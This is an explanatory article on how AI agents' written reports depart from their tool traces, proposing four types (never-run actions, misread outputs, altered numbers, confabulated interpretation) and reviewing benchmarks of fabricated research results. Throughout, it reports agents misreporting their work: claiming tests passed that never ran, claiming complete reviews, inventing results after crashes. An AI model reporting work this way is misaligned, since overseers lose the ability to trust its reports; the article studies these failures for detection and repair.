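# Four ways an AI agent's report can depart from what its tools returned: never-run actions, misread outputs, altered numbers and confabulated interpretation

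## How an agent's report is produced and what it can be checked against

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting actions from software tools and reading what they return, until it writes a report of what it did and found. Programmers use such agents to edit and test code, and scientists use them to run experiments and analyse data. The report may be two lines or a full paper. The person who set the task has usually not watched the work and often has only the report to go on, but the report can be wrong even when every tool worked perfectly.

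### One pass of the loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out any actions. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of two classifiers, A and B, does better on a dataset. The harness sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool, such as a command line, and gives its arguments, in this case a command to run the training script on classifier A. The harness runs the command, and the script might print "accuracy: 0.8714". The harness appends this tool output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then request the same for classifier B. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding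 agent Codex, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots, and there too a reply with no tool call closes the task and its text reports the outcome. Bolin's example of such a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". In the bare loop, that message ends the turn whether or not the file exists. Some harnesses also check the outcome. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts among the necessary parts a verifier, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's report.

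### Two records of one run

The harness executes the tool calls and records each one with its output. This record is called the trace. The model writes the report, so the report may not match the trace.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their traces across thousands of sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. In one report, an agent wrote "All tests pass," but it had not run the tests. The session's trace held twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches over the test files. Another agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its trace showed only calls that inspected an existing automated check, followed by some file reads. A checkable statement like these is a claim, and a claim that does not match the trace is a departure.

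Some claims are easy to check against a trace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then counted which files they had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted if any tool call returned one line unique to it. Over 1,140 runs with twelve models, the agents opened every file in 32.1% of runs. In 35.9% of runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review that the trace contradicts. The files fitted in every model's context window, the maximum text it can take in at once, so lack of room does not explain why agents left files unopened.

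Other claims need judgement, which is less reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to label whether the trace supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. They then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model had labelled 66 as supported, while the human coder labelled 36. They drew no conclusions from the model's labels because the disagreement was so large.

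The trace also has limits. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that saved traces could not show whether a cap on the length of tool outputs had ever taken effect, because they kept only a 2,000-character preview of each output. Agents may also hand work to subagents, whose calls can sit in separate files. Smyth and colleagues had to collect those files before measuring anything, because a file that a subagent had read would otherwise have looked unread. A trace also shows what a tool returned, which may itself be wrong. If the training script computes accuracy on the wrong data, comparing the report with the trace will not reveal this fault in the experiment, and a report that matches the trace exactly can still mislead about the classifier.

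### Why the report is not a printout of the trace

Among the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report has to select and condense. The model also writes from its context, the text that the harness sends it at that moment, rather than from the trace, and a tool output can change considerably before it reaches that context.

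The harness may cut a tool's output before the model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) measures its authors' own harness, which destroyed a third of all tool results by cutting long ones at a fixed point. Two of the seven agent frameworks it surveys cut outputs the same way. If a training script prints its accuracy on the last line, such a cut can remove the one line the researcher wanted.

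How often tool outputs are truncated depends heavily on the harness. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 outputs from coding agents whose harness allowed up to 100,000 characters per output and whose tools mostly returned short ones. Only 518 outputs (0.92%) carried a truncation marker, but they were spread over 367 of 600 runs, so most runs had at least one. When the marker came with advice on narrowing the query, the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the marker appeared alone.

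Other harnesses store the full output separately. ToolRegistry, a library for agent tools, can save a large result to a file and give the model a shortened version with a header showing the original size, according to its *Result Size Management* documentation. Developers have to turn on saving.

Harnesses do this trimming mostly to cut costs, since the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in their tool outputs, counting a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it. A harness could therefore drop most of this output without losing anything the agent would use, but it is hard to know in advance which lines the agent will need for its report.

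In a long run, the harness also compacts the conversation when it nears the limit of the context window, replacing the history with something shorter. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a two-stage version. The harness first replaces the bodies of older long outputs with a placeholder, and if that does not free enough room, it summarises the older history in a single message. The agent can still see the original detail, but only if it retrieves it.

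A model writes this kind of summary, and the agent reads it as fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Earlier tool outputs supported only four of those entries; 22 had no support in any output, and three contradicted an output. Because all 35 runs had failed, these figures do not show how often summaries are wrong in general. The failures were also in actions rather than reports, but a report written after compaction draws on the same summary.

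Even if none of this happens and "accuracy: 0.8714" is intact in the context when the model starts its report, the model can't copy and paste it. It generates the report one token at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it, and it produces the figure the same way as the rest of the text. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that neither the training objective nor the decoding procedure guarantees exact reproduction. It adds that some models seem to represent numbers digit by digit, which would explain why their errors tend to be wrong digits rather than slightly shifted values.

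Current models copy well most of the time. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) summarises recent experiments, including one in which frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly. But when given 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters on one occasion and 224 on another. In a different experiment, models made more errors as strings grew longer and contained more repeated passages. That study suggests that models keep their place by the similarity of the surrounding text rather than by position. A results table with many near-identical rows plausibly poses the same problem.

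### Hallucination and its older divisions

False text from a language model is usually called hallucination. In computer vision, the word was once a neutral term for adding plausible detail to a blurred image. In machine translation, it came to mean an error in which the translation is unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025).

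Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew the best-known distinction between types of hallucination. They had annotators compare one-sentence machine summaries with the 500 BBC articles they summarised and mark whatever the article did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as the likely rival of a candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the source lacks. Another summary of the same article gave the election year as 2016, which was not in the article.

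A summary is *faithful* if it stays with its source and *factual* if it is true of the world. The year "2016" happened to be right, so it was factual but not faithful. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but they were willing to accept true ones that made for a better summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the two notions coincide for researchers who treat the source itself as the fact.

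Chatbots often answer without being given a source, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reorganizes the earlier classification around the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. Crediting Edison with the telephone is a factuality hallucination. Saying the Nile begins in a mountain range, when the supplied passage places its origin in the Great Lakes region, is a faithfulness hallucination.

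These divisions, such as the one between contradicting a source and adding to it, work less well when the source is a record of the agent's own actions. A news article leaves out most of what is true, so the absence of "2016" doesn't show that the year is wrong. But a complete trace includes every tool call, so if an agent reports that it pushed its changes to a server and the trace contains no such command, the claim both adds to the source and contradicts it.

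The tolerance for true additions also fails for agent reports. Suppose the agent never trains classifier B but reports an accuracy it remembers from a published paper, and the figure happens to be right. In a news summary this would pass as background knowledge, but in a report on an experiment it is seriously misleading, because the researcher will take the number for a measurement from this run. "The source" can also mean either the output the tool returned or the version that reached the model. If a report is faithful to a faulty summary in the context but not to the trace, the compaction needs fixing.

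Researchers have begun to adapt the vocabulary to agents. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends hallucination to actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, history or observations. In one case, an agent fails to switch chat windows, continues as if it had, and sends one colleague's password information to another. But the benchmark judges the agent's next action rather than its report, and the agent could still report that mistake accurately. *HINTBench* (2026) has annotators judge an action and the later report of it separately, as when an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the message was sent. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has one label for claimed actions that are missing from the trace and another for false claims of success. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints by what the agent misrepresented. The most common subject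 was the agent's own actions, with 679 cases, compared with 213 for the state of its environment.

Liu and colleagues prefer to keep the single term "hallucination" and define it precisely. On their account, every test for hallucination assumes a reference world *W* that determines what is true, a view *V* of the part the model could see, and a policy *P* for resolving conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under *W* and *P*. This scheme fits an agent's report easily, with *W* as the trace, *V* as whatever the harness passed to the model, and *P* as a rule that ranks the trace above the model's memory.

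The scheme specifies what to check a report against, but it labels each claim only as true, false or unknown. Liu and colleagues themselves object that "hallucination" covers both models with a wrong picture of the world and models that training has pushed towards confident answers regardless, and they want to reserve the word for the first kind. Comparing a false sentence with the trace does not show which of these produced it. The agent that wrote "All tests pass" may have lost track of what it had run, or training may have rewarded sentences like that one. The trace can often show where between tool and report the departure arose, which is more useful to someone trying to fix it.

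An agent's report can depart from what its tools returned in four ways. A never-run action is one that the report describes but the agent never took, such as training classifier B when no call trained it. A misread output is one that the agent received but misunderstood. An altered number is one that the tools did not return for the quantity described, either because the value changed or because it belongs to something else. A confabulated interpretation is an explanation of a result, or a generalisation from it, that the outputs do not support.

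## The four types and how to tell them apart

A reader can classify a departure by checking one claim from the report against the trace with four tests, in a fixed order. The first test the claim fails determines the type of departure.

### The tests in order

1. Does the trace hold a completed call for the action that the claim describes? If not, the claim reports a never-run action.
2. Did the agent understand the output correctly? If it took the output to mean something else, the claim rests on a misread output.
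3. Does the reported value match the output for that quantity? If not, the claim contains an altered number.
4. Do the outputs support the explanation or generalisation in the claim? If not, the claim is a confabulated interpretation.

Not every test applies to every claim; a sentence without a number, for example, needs no comparison of values. A claim that passes all the tests that apply to it matches the trace, but the report can still mislead by leaving something out.

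The four tests follow the path from the tool to the report, because an agent can't misread an output that no tool produced, and nobody can compare a value with an output that doesn't exist. Annotators for *HINTBench*, a benchmark of agent runs that contain unsafe mistakes, similarly ask five questions about a faulty step in a fixed order and assign the first label that applies. In both cases, the order keeps the labelling consistent but doesn't rank failures by severity, since a confabulated explanation can do far more damage than a claim about one extra run.

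A call counts as completed if the harness executed it and the tool returned what the action should produce. Calls by subagents count too. A claim can imply an action without mentioning it. For example, "All tests pass" implies that the agent ran the tests, so if the agent ran none, the claim reports a never-run action.

Nobody can directly observe what an agent understood, so identifying a misread output requires indirect evidence, such as a conclusion in the report, a note the agent wrote between calls, or its next action. A wrong number alone is not enough, because the agent may have read the output correctly and made a mistake while writing. An output's meaning includes the units and conventions given in the tool's documentation.

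A reported value can be compared with a tool's output only if both give the same metric for the same run and dataset. Ordinary rounding is fine, and the agent can also report a figure it calculated correctly from the outputs.

Confabulated interpretation is the hardest of the four types to identify. A reader can work out what output an explanation would need to count as a finding, then look for that output in the trace. An explanation presented as a guess is not confabulated in this sense, since it isn't presented as a finding.

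### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher asks an agent to compare two variants of a protein, A and B, by running a program three times on each. The program predicts how strongly a variant binds to a target molecule. It prints one score per run, with a note that more negative scores mean stronger binding. The agent never launches the third run for A, so the trace holds only two scores for A, −8.2 and −7.9. It holds three for B, −7.1, −7.3 and −7.2.

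An accurate report would give A's mean as −8.05 over two runs and B's as −7.2 over three, and conclude that the program predicts stronger binding for A. The agent might instead write any of these four sentences.

If the report describes "three runs of each", the third run of A is a never-run action, because the trace has no such run. Reporting it makes the result look better supported than it is, even if every score in the report is correct.

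The claim "B binds more strongly, having the higher score" rests on a misread output. The agent reported the scores correctly, and −7.2 is higher than −8.05, but a higher score here means weaker binding, which the agent got backwards despite the program's note. A script that compared every number in the report with the trace would find nothing wrong.

"A averages −8.5" contains an altered number, because A's mean is −8.05. Dropping the zero could produce this error. "A averages −7.2" would also contain an altered number, because it gives B's mean as A's.

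The sentence "A binds better because of an extra hydrogen bond" contains two claims. The outputs support the first, at least as a prediction, because both of A's scores are more negative than all three of B's. But the program printed only scores, and no other tool returned anything about either variant's structure. The hydrogen bond explanation is therefore a confabulated interpretation, even if the bond turns out to exist.

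Small changes in wording can change how a statement is classified. "A binds better, perhaps because of an extra hydrogen bond" is acceptable because "perhaps" marks the explanation as a guess. "Structural analysis showed an extra hydrogen bond in A" reports a never-run action, because the agent did no structural analysis.

### Borderline cases

Some departures seem to fit two types, and a few rules settle most of them.

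A failed call followed by an invented result is a never-run action. Suppose the agent did launch A's third run, the program crashed, and the report gives a third score of −8.1 anyway. The trace contains a call, but not a completed one. In a similar case from *HINTBench*, an agent was looking up hotel addresses, and its lookup for a Marriott in Miami timed out and returned no address. The agent then said it had retrieved all the addresses and gave one for the Marriott. *HINTBench* classes this as a factual error because the invented address is a false statement about the outside world. Under the four tests it is a never-run action because the successful lookup that the agent described never took place.

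An agent that reports an error message as a result has misread an output. Suppose the operating system kills A's third run, the harness records "exit code −9", and the agent enters −9 as the third score. A strict reading of the order would make this a never-run action, since the call did not complete, but the reported value came from an output the agent received. When a call fails, the departure is a misread output if the reported content comes from the error message, and a never-run action if the content appears nowhere in the trace.

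Sometimes the agent reports only success, so there is no content to look for. When an agent reported an email as sent after the email tool had returned a failure, for example, the trace usually can't show whether the agent overlooked the failure or took it for a confirmation. Unless the agent's notes reveal a misreading, the claim still counts as a never-run action.

Counts of actions are easy to misclassify because they look like results. Machine-learning researchers often repeat an experiment with different seeds, the numbers that set its random choices. If a report says "ten seeds" when nine ran, the error is a never-run action rather than an altered number, because the claim is about what the agent did and the tenth run is missing from the trace. This holds even if one command was supposed to launch all ten runs and finished without completing the tenth.

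Misread outputs and altered numbers are harder to tell apart. *HINTBench* gives the example of a tool that returns a hotel price of $120 and an agent that tells the user $90. Without further evidence, this is an altered number. If the agent had also written "the discount brings this to $90" when the output mentions no discount, it would be a misread output.

A trace can also show that the agent had the right figure before it lost it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks and examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best. In seven of those runs, the main failure was that the model reached a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. One model computed a cost allocation correctly and then rescaled the weights. If the wrong figure reaches the report in a case like this, it is an altered number, because the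 agent had already worked out the right one.

### When one departure causes the next

One departure often leads to another. In the binding example, suppose the agent assumes that A's third run happened and fills in a score of −9.4. The mean of −8.2, −7.9 and −9.4 is −8.5, so the report contains the same sentence as before, "A averages −8.5", but this time the arithmetic is correct and the error comes from a run that never happened. Someone who labels the sentence an altered number will look for a mistake in the calculation and won't find one. If the agent then explains why A binds so much more strongly than B, the explanation also depends on the made-up score.

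The label should therefore go to the earliest departure in the chain, the invented run. Removing it also corrects the average, but correcting only the average would leave the invented run in the report. Counting each departure separately would make one fault look like three.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, apply a similar rule to failed runs in general. They collected 170 failed runs and looked in each for the critical failure, which they define as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Runs often contained several failures. Annotators marked 295 in 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files.

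One Magentic-One run shows how a late symptom can hide the cause of a failure. The coordinating agent assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned accordingly. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run and the agent gave an ungrounded final answer. Barke and colleagues' automatic diagnosis tool identified the safety filter as the cause, but the human label attributed the failure to the imagined download.

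It also matters whether the agents recover from an error. In another run, a web-browsing agent failed to open some documents, and an earlier dataset recorded this as the decisive failure. But the coordinating agent recovered by passing the job to a file-handling agent, which then tried to read a file at a path that did not exist. The run never got past this second error. Similarly, if an agent notices a misreading and corrects it before writing its report, the report contains no departure to label.

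A chain can also start with something that isn't a departure. In the misdirected password case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues trace the trouble to a badly formed click command, which came before the agent's belief that it had changed windows. Benchek and colleagues describe an agent that reviewed a law firm's accounts without opening the document that contained the controlling rule. It then took a zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment, missing $23,500 in fees booked to the wrong account. Failing to open a file is a mistake in the work, and it becomes a departure only if the report claims that the agent opened it. In such cases the label still goes to the first false claim, with the cause noted beside it.

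Some statistical evidence suggests that one error leads to others. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates between language models. After agreeing too early, the models ignored a tool result 2.79 times as often as in a baseline matched for round and length of debate. This is a correlation, and it comes from debates rather than reports, but it fits the pattern in the individual cases.

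Not every pair of departures forms a chain. *HINTBench* includes a banking run in which the transaction list showed a January rent payment of $1,200 and the agent told the user $1,300. Later in the run, a request to update the user's address timed out, and the agent reported the address as updated. Neither error caused the other, so each needs its own label. *HINTBench* has annotators label every faulty step separately rather than compress several errors into one. Annotators can still single out the earliest link in a chain, as long as they also record which departures belong to that chain.

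Finding the earliest link takes time. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical run, or 62.5 hours on the whole set. Their automatic tool, with GPT-5 as its judge, picked the right step in 82.5% of runs from an incident-handling system, where the median run had three steps. Its accuracy was 42.7% on customer-service runs, where the median was 36 steps, and about 36% on the Magentic-One runs.

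### How published schemes divide the same errors

Several research groups have sorted agent failures into types for other purposes, but none of their schemes has exactly these four. The table shows where each type would fall in five of those schemes. The last column gives the groups' agreement figures, mostly as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Scheme | Never-run action | Misread output | Altered number | Confabulated interpretation | Reported agreement |
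|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unfaithful to history or to observations | Unfaithful to observations | Unfaithful to observations | No category | Model judges matched human scores on 76–77% of 160 samples |
| Barke and colleagues | Invention of new information | Own category | Invention, or misinterpretation of tool output | Invention of new information | Kappa 0.89, on type of failure |
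| *HINTBench* | State, or factual if the agent invented content | Factual, or state if about a call's status | Factual | Factual | Kappa 0.54, on whether to accept a run |
| Benchek and colleagues | "Tool not used", which covers only the missing call | Own category | "Final output mistake" and others | Reasoning failure | Kappa 0.857, on grading answers |
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | Execution misrepresentation | No category | Execution misrepresentation | No category; nearest is confidence miscalibration | Kappa 0.71, on type of failure |

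The schemes differ mainly in what they sort by. Zhang and colleagues sort faults by what an action contradicts, so misreading a file listing and assuming that a failed click worked can both count as unfaithful to observations. This grouping is less useful for reports, because the two faults need different checks.

*HINTBench* classifies a false statement about the outside world as a factual error and one about the agent's own progress as a state error. The factual category explicitly covers judgements that are unsupported, contradicted or misread, so it includes parts of all four types. Never-run actions fall into both categories. The unsent email is a state error and the invented hotel address is a factual error, although in both cases the call failed and the agent reported success.

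Barke and colleagues give misread outputs their own category. But their "invention of new information" category applies whenever an agent "introduces, removes, or alters information" without grounds, so it could include an invented run, a changed digit, an unsupported explanation or an omission. Their checklist of yes/no questions also leaves some overlap between categories. The sentence "A averages −8.5" could count as invention, because the value appears in no output, or as misinterpretation, because that category includes a "clear computation/logic error relative to the output".

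Benchek and colleagues come closest to separating the types, with 39 subclasses in seven groups. They distinguish misunderstanding a tool's output from a "final output mistake", in which the agent does all the analysis correctly and then misstates the result. They also have a subclass for attributing information to a source that doesn't contain it, which resembles a misattributed number. They have no label for claiming an action that never happened. "Tool not used" describes an agent that picks the right tool but doesn't call it, regardless of what it later tells the user.

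None of their 74 labelled failures fell under tool use or under presentation, the group that includes mistakes in the final output. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because an LLM judge (a language model that grades or checks another model's work) gave each run a single label, so a misstated figure would not show up in a run with a bigger problem. Some of the failures labelled as reasoning could also be classified differently. In one, a model treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted $15,000 balance. If the model then reported that the donor had given authorisation, the four tests would classify that claim as based on a misread output.

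*Babysitting AI Agents* defines execution misrepresentation as false claims about whether, how or in what order actions took place, plus any mismatch between the recorded execution and the reported outcome. The category therefore combines never-run actions with many altered numbers. It accounts for 10.3% of the 6,623 failures that the study extracted from users' Reddit posts. This is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false. The study also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the number who had encountered each failure was almost uncorrelated with its ranking on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03).

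The category for misread outputs may be missing because of the source. A user can complain that a statement in a report is wrong, but would usually need the trace to tell that the agent received the correct output and misunderstood it.

### How well annotators agree

Only two of the kappa figures in the table measure whether people assign the same type to the same failure. The highest, 0.89, comes from three annotators who applied Barke and colleagues' nine categories to 30 runs. This is encouraging because it shows that people can agree on what went wrong in a long trace. But the runs came from the three settings that had shaped the categories, and each annotator had to give only one label per critical failure. The 0.71 for *Babysitting AI Agents* comes from two of its authors, who labelled 95 posts. They classified users' descriptions and had no traces to consult.

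The other kappas measure agreement on different judgments, so neither shows that people can tell a misread output from an altered number. In *HINTBench*, three annotators decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs into the benchmark. They were unanimous on 71% of them, and the benchmark kept only runs that all three accepted. For Benchek and colleagues, three accounting experts judged whether answers met 1,687 grading criteria.

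Annotators probably agree less when categories are finer. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators label 200 failed debates and measured the overlap between their sets of labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels beneath them. Annotators would have fewer chances to disagree with four types than with 39 subclasses, but they would still have to judge when an agent's notes show a misreading and when an explanation goes beyond the evidence. No study has yet measured how often they would agree on these judgments.

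Language models often fail at the more basic task of finding the faulty step. On *HINTBench*'s synthetic runs, GPT-5.5 labelled 17.6% of the steps with factual errors correctly and 20.2% incorrectly, and missed the other 62.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a similar share of the factual errors but correctly labelled 47.4% of the state errors, about twice GPT-5.5's rate. Newer models may do better. With either of these two as the judge, a low count of factual errors would mostly have reflected errors the judge missed.

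## What a single count of fabricated results hides

Benchmarks for research agents often publish a single rate, the share of tasks or papers in which a judge found fabricated or otherwise untrustworthy results. That rate may be enough for an editor deciding whether to accept agent-written papers unchecked, but a developer trying to fix the agent needs to know which kinds of departure it includes, because two agents with the same rate can have different faults.

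### The 80% figure

A widely quoted figure is that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results about 80% of the time. It comes from Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), whose *MLR-Bench* is a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops. For the experimental stage, they gave ten tasks to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An LLM judge with access to the code and logs found that in eight of the ten, the results were based on "synthesized or placeholder data" instead of a real experiment.

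Ten tasks is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten is about 44% to 97%. The model also dates from early 2025.

Chen and colleagues read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. Often the code had crashed or a software dependency was missing, and the agent had generated simulated results instead of real ones. It did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

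The four tests would classify such a paper by its wording. If it describes a crashed training run as finished, it reports a never-run action. If it says openly that the results are simulated, it doesn't depart from what the tools returned. The numbers may also be copied correctly. A script that draws a random accuracy near 0.87 might print "accuracy: 0.8714", and if the paper gives 0.8714, a tool that compares numbers with outputs will find a match. So the 80% doesn't show how often the agent altered a number, and a tool that caught every altered number might not reduce that figure.

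In a follow-up analysis of complete papers, Chen and colleagues split the errors into four kinds, but these still mix different departures. "Faked experimental results" covers both invented data and experiments that never took place. "Hallucinated methodology" means that the paper describes a technique the code doesn't implement, which is usually a never-run action too. The other two are incorrect citations and mathematical errors. Because Chen and colleagues wanted errors that people could verify objectively, they left out conclusions that don't follow from the method, which excludes most confabulated interpretations.

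Human annotators then checked the judges' flags using the evidence the judges had supplied, so they could remove false alarms but were unlikely to find errors the judges had missed.

The closest thing to an update is *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026), which ran the same ten tasks with three newer Claude models. The models wrote 30 papers using the agent system from *MLR-Bench*, and two automatic analysers agreed that 11 of them were based on real data. With *YouRA*'s own system, which keeps a persistent record of hypotheses, results and failures, the figure was 27 of 30. The other 19 papers from the older system were not necessarily fabricated, since the analysers also had a category for synthetic data, which a paper can use legitimately.

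Woo and colleagues also had three people check 270 errors that LLM judges had flagged. The checkers confirmed 75% of the flags overall, but 90% of those for hallucinated methodology, 75% for faked results, 71% for mathematical errors and only 52% for nonexistent citations. Applying the overall rate to every kind of error would therefore underestimate the methodology errors and greatly overestimate the nonexistent citations.

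### 114 failures in 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger benchmark and breaks its failures down further. The benchmark's 15 open research problems range from quantum computing to materials science and come from ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories. For each problem, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own earlier paper and set out what it would have to show to succeed. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems and submitted 135 papers, along with their code and logs.

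The agents had no time limit, and the harness relaunched them up to five times if their work was incomplete. Their instructions included the rule that every number in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

OpenAI's model GPT-6-Astra graded each paper four times against a list of integrity criteria. A paper met a criterion if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it passed the integrity check only if it met every criterion. By this standard, 114 of the 135 papers failed. Of the 21 that passed, GPT-6-Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6-Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four.

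Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. The last column of the table shows which of the four types of departure could fall under each category.

| Category of failure | Papers | Share of the 114 | Types it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | 79% | Mainly never-run actions |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 75% | Altered numbers, misread outputs, or results invented for never-run actions |
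| False claims of completed work | 68 | 60% | Never-run actions |
| Held-out test data used in development | 23 | 20% | None, unless the paper denies it |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 18% | Confabulated interpretations, or omissions |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 | 13% | Altered numbers or never-run actions |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 2% | Never-run actions |

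The last row counts hard-coded results, which are closest to what most people imagine when they hear that an agent fabricated its results. A hard-coded result is a value the agent typed into the code, so the program prints it without computing it. The judge found these in only two papers, while 90 had a mismatch between the paper and its code.

The categories overlap, with counts that add up to 304 across 114 failing papers, an average of 2.7 per paper. Since 90 papers had a code mismatch and 85 had contradictory numbers, at least 61 must have had both. The counts can't show whether these were separate mistakes. If an agent skips an experiment, describes it anyway and makes up a result, that one missing run could put the paper in all three of the largest categories.

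Misread outputs have no category of their own. If an agent misunderstands a log and reports the wrong figure, the judge can only record that the number contradicts the evidence.

Lee and colleagues tested their judge against the scientists, who each read three agent-written follow-ups to their own paper. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. This is good evidence for the scientific grading but weaker evidence for the integrity counts, because Lee and colleagues didn't ask the scientists to compare the papers with the logs.

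### The same judgments, criterion by criterion

The benchmark released all 540 gradings, four for each paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used them to count failures by criterion instead of by paper. Across the 135 papers, the judge had applied integrity criteria 2,376 times, about 18 per paper, and recorded 469 failures. Only 20% of the individual checks failed, even though 84% of the papers did.

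Both figures are correct, and they differ mostly because a paper fails if it misses even one criterion. If a paper had a 90% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, and the criteria were independent, it would meet all 18 only 15% of the time. Real failures cluster in certain papers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a long checklist can produce a high failure rate even when most checks pass. When Lee and colleagues instead passed any paper that met at least 90% of its criteria, the number of passing papers rose from 21 to 31.

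Failure rates varied widely between criteria. The judge found failures in 52% of checks on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of checks on whether numbers could be traced to recorded outputs, and 26% of checks on claims about what the agent had executed. The rate was 5% for selective reporting, and 1% each for hard-coded values and for using someone else's code.

A low rate may mean that a fault is hard to detect rather than rare. For example, selective reporting is hard to spot if the agent kept no record of the runs it left out. But hard-coded values are in the code, where the judge could look for them, so the 1% rate for them is more convincing.

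The judge's written justifications give examples of the common failures. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds when nine had run. A third described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed, and a fourth described a term in the model that the final simulation never applied.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that in each case the paper describes something close to what the agent did. All four cases would count as never-run actions, even the two that look like wrong numbers. The benchmark's criteria are more informative than its overall verdict, but they don't separate the four types of departure either.

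Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because invented results call for detection and sanctions, while real results attached to the wrong experiment call for better record-keeping. They labelled individual numbers by hand and found that most of the unsupported ones were of the second kind.

Pooling the agents can also give the misleading impression that they lose track of their work in long runs. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slower agents were also less reliable. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem, the effect of run length was close to zero and not statistically significant. A developer who shortened the runs because of the pooled figures would probably have gained nothing.

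### A second judge

GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the agent with the most passing papers, so another judge might have reached different verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt, criteria and scoring code. Claude passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

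Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because each judge gave the same answer on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a paper more than once. Claude marked individual integrity criteria as failed only 5.4 percentage points less often on average than the other judge, but this doubled the number of passing papers because a single criterion can decide the verdict.

Some of the leniency could be favouritism. The failure rate Claude reported was 8.6 points lower than GPT-6-Astra's on papers by Anthropic's agents, 3.8 points lower on those by open-weight models and 2.2 points lower on those by OpenAI's. With so few papers, these differences could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause of the differences.

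Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's making the fewest errors and the open-weight models the most. The ranking therefore seems to depend less on the choice of judge than the pass rate does, at least in this sample. Nobody has checked the disputed criteria by hand, so it isn't known which judge was right more often. The count of 114 failures is best read as the result of a single judge applying a strict rule.

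### Separate counts for each failure

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 45 kinds of failure separately. They ran eight agent systems on 100 research tasks each, and an automated judge examined the code, data, logs and report from each of the 800 runs. It recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run.

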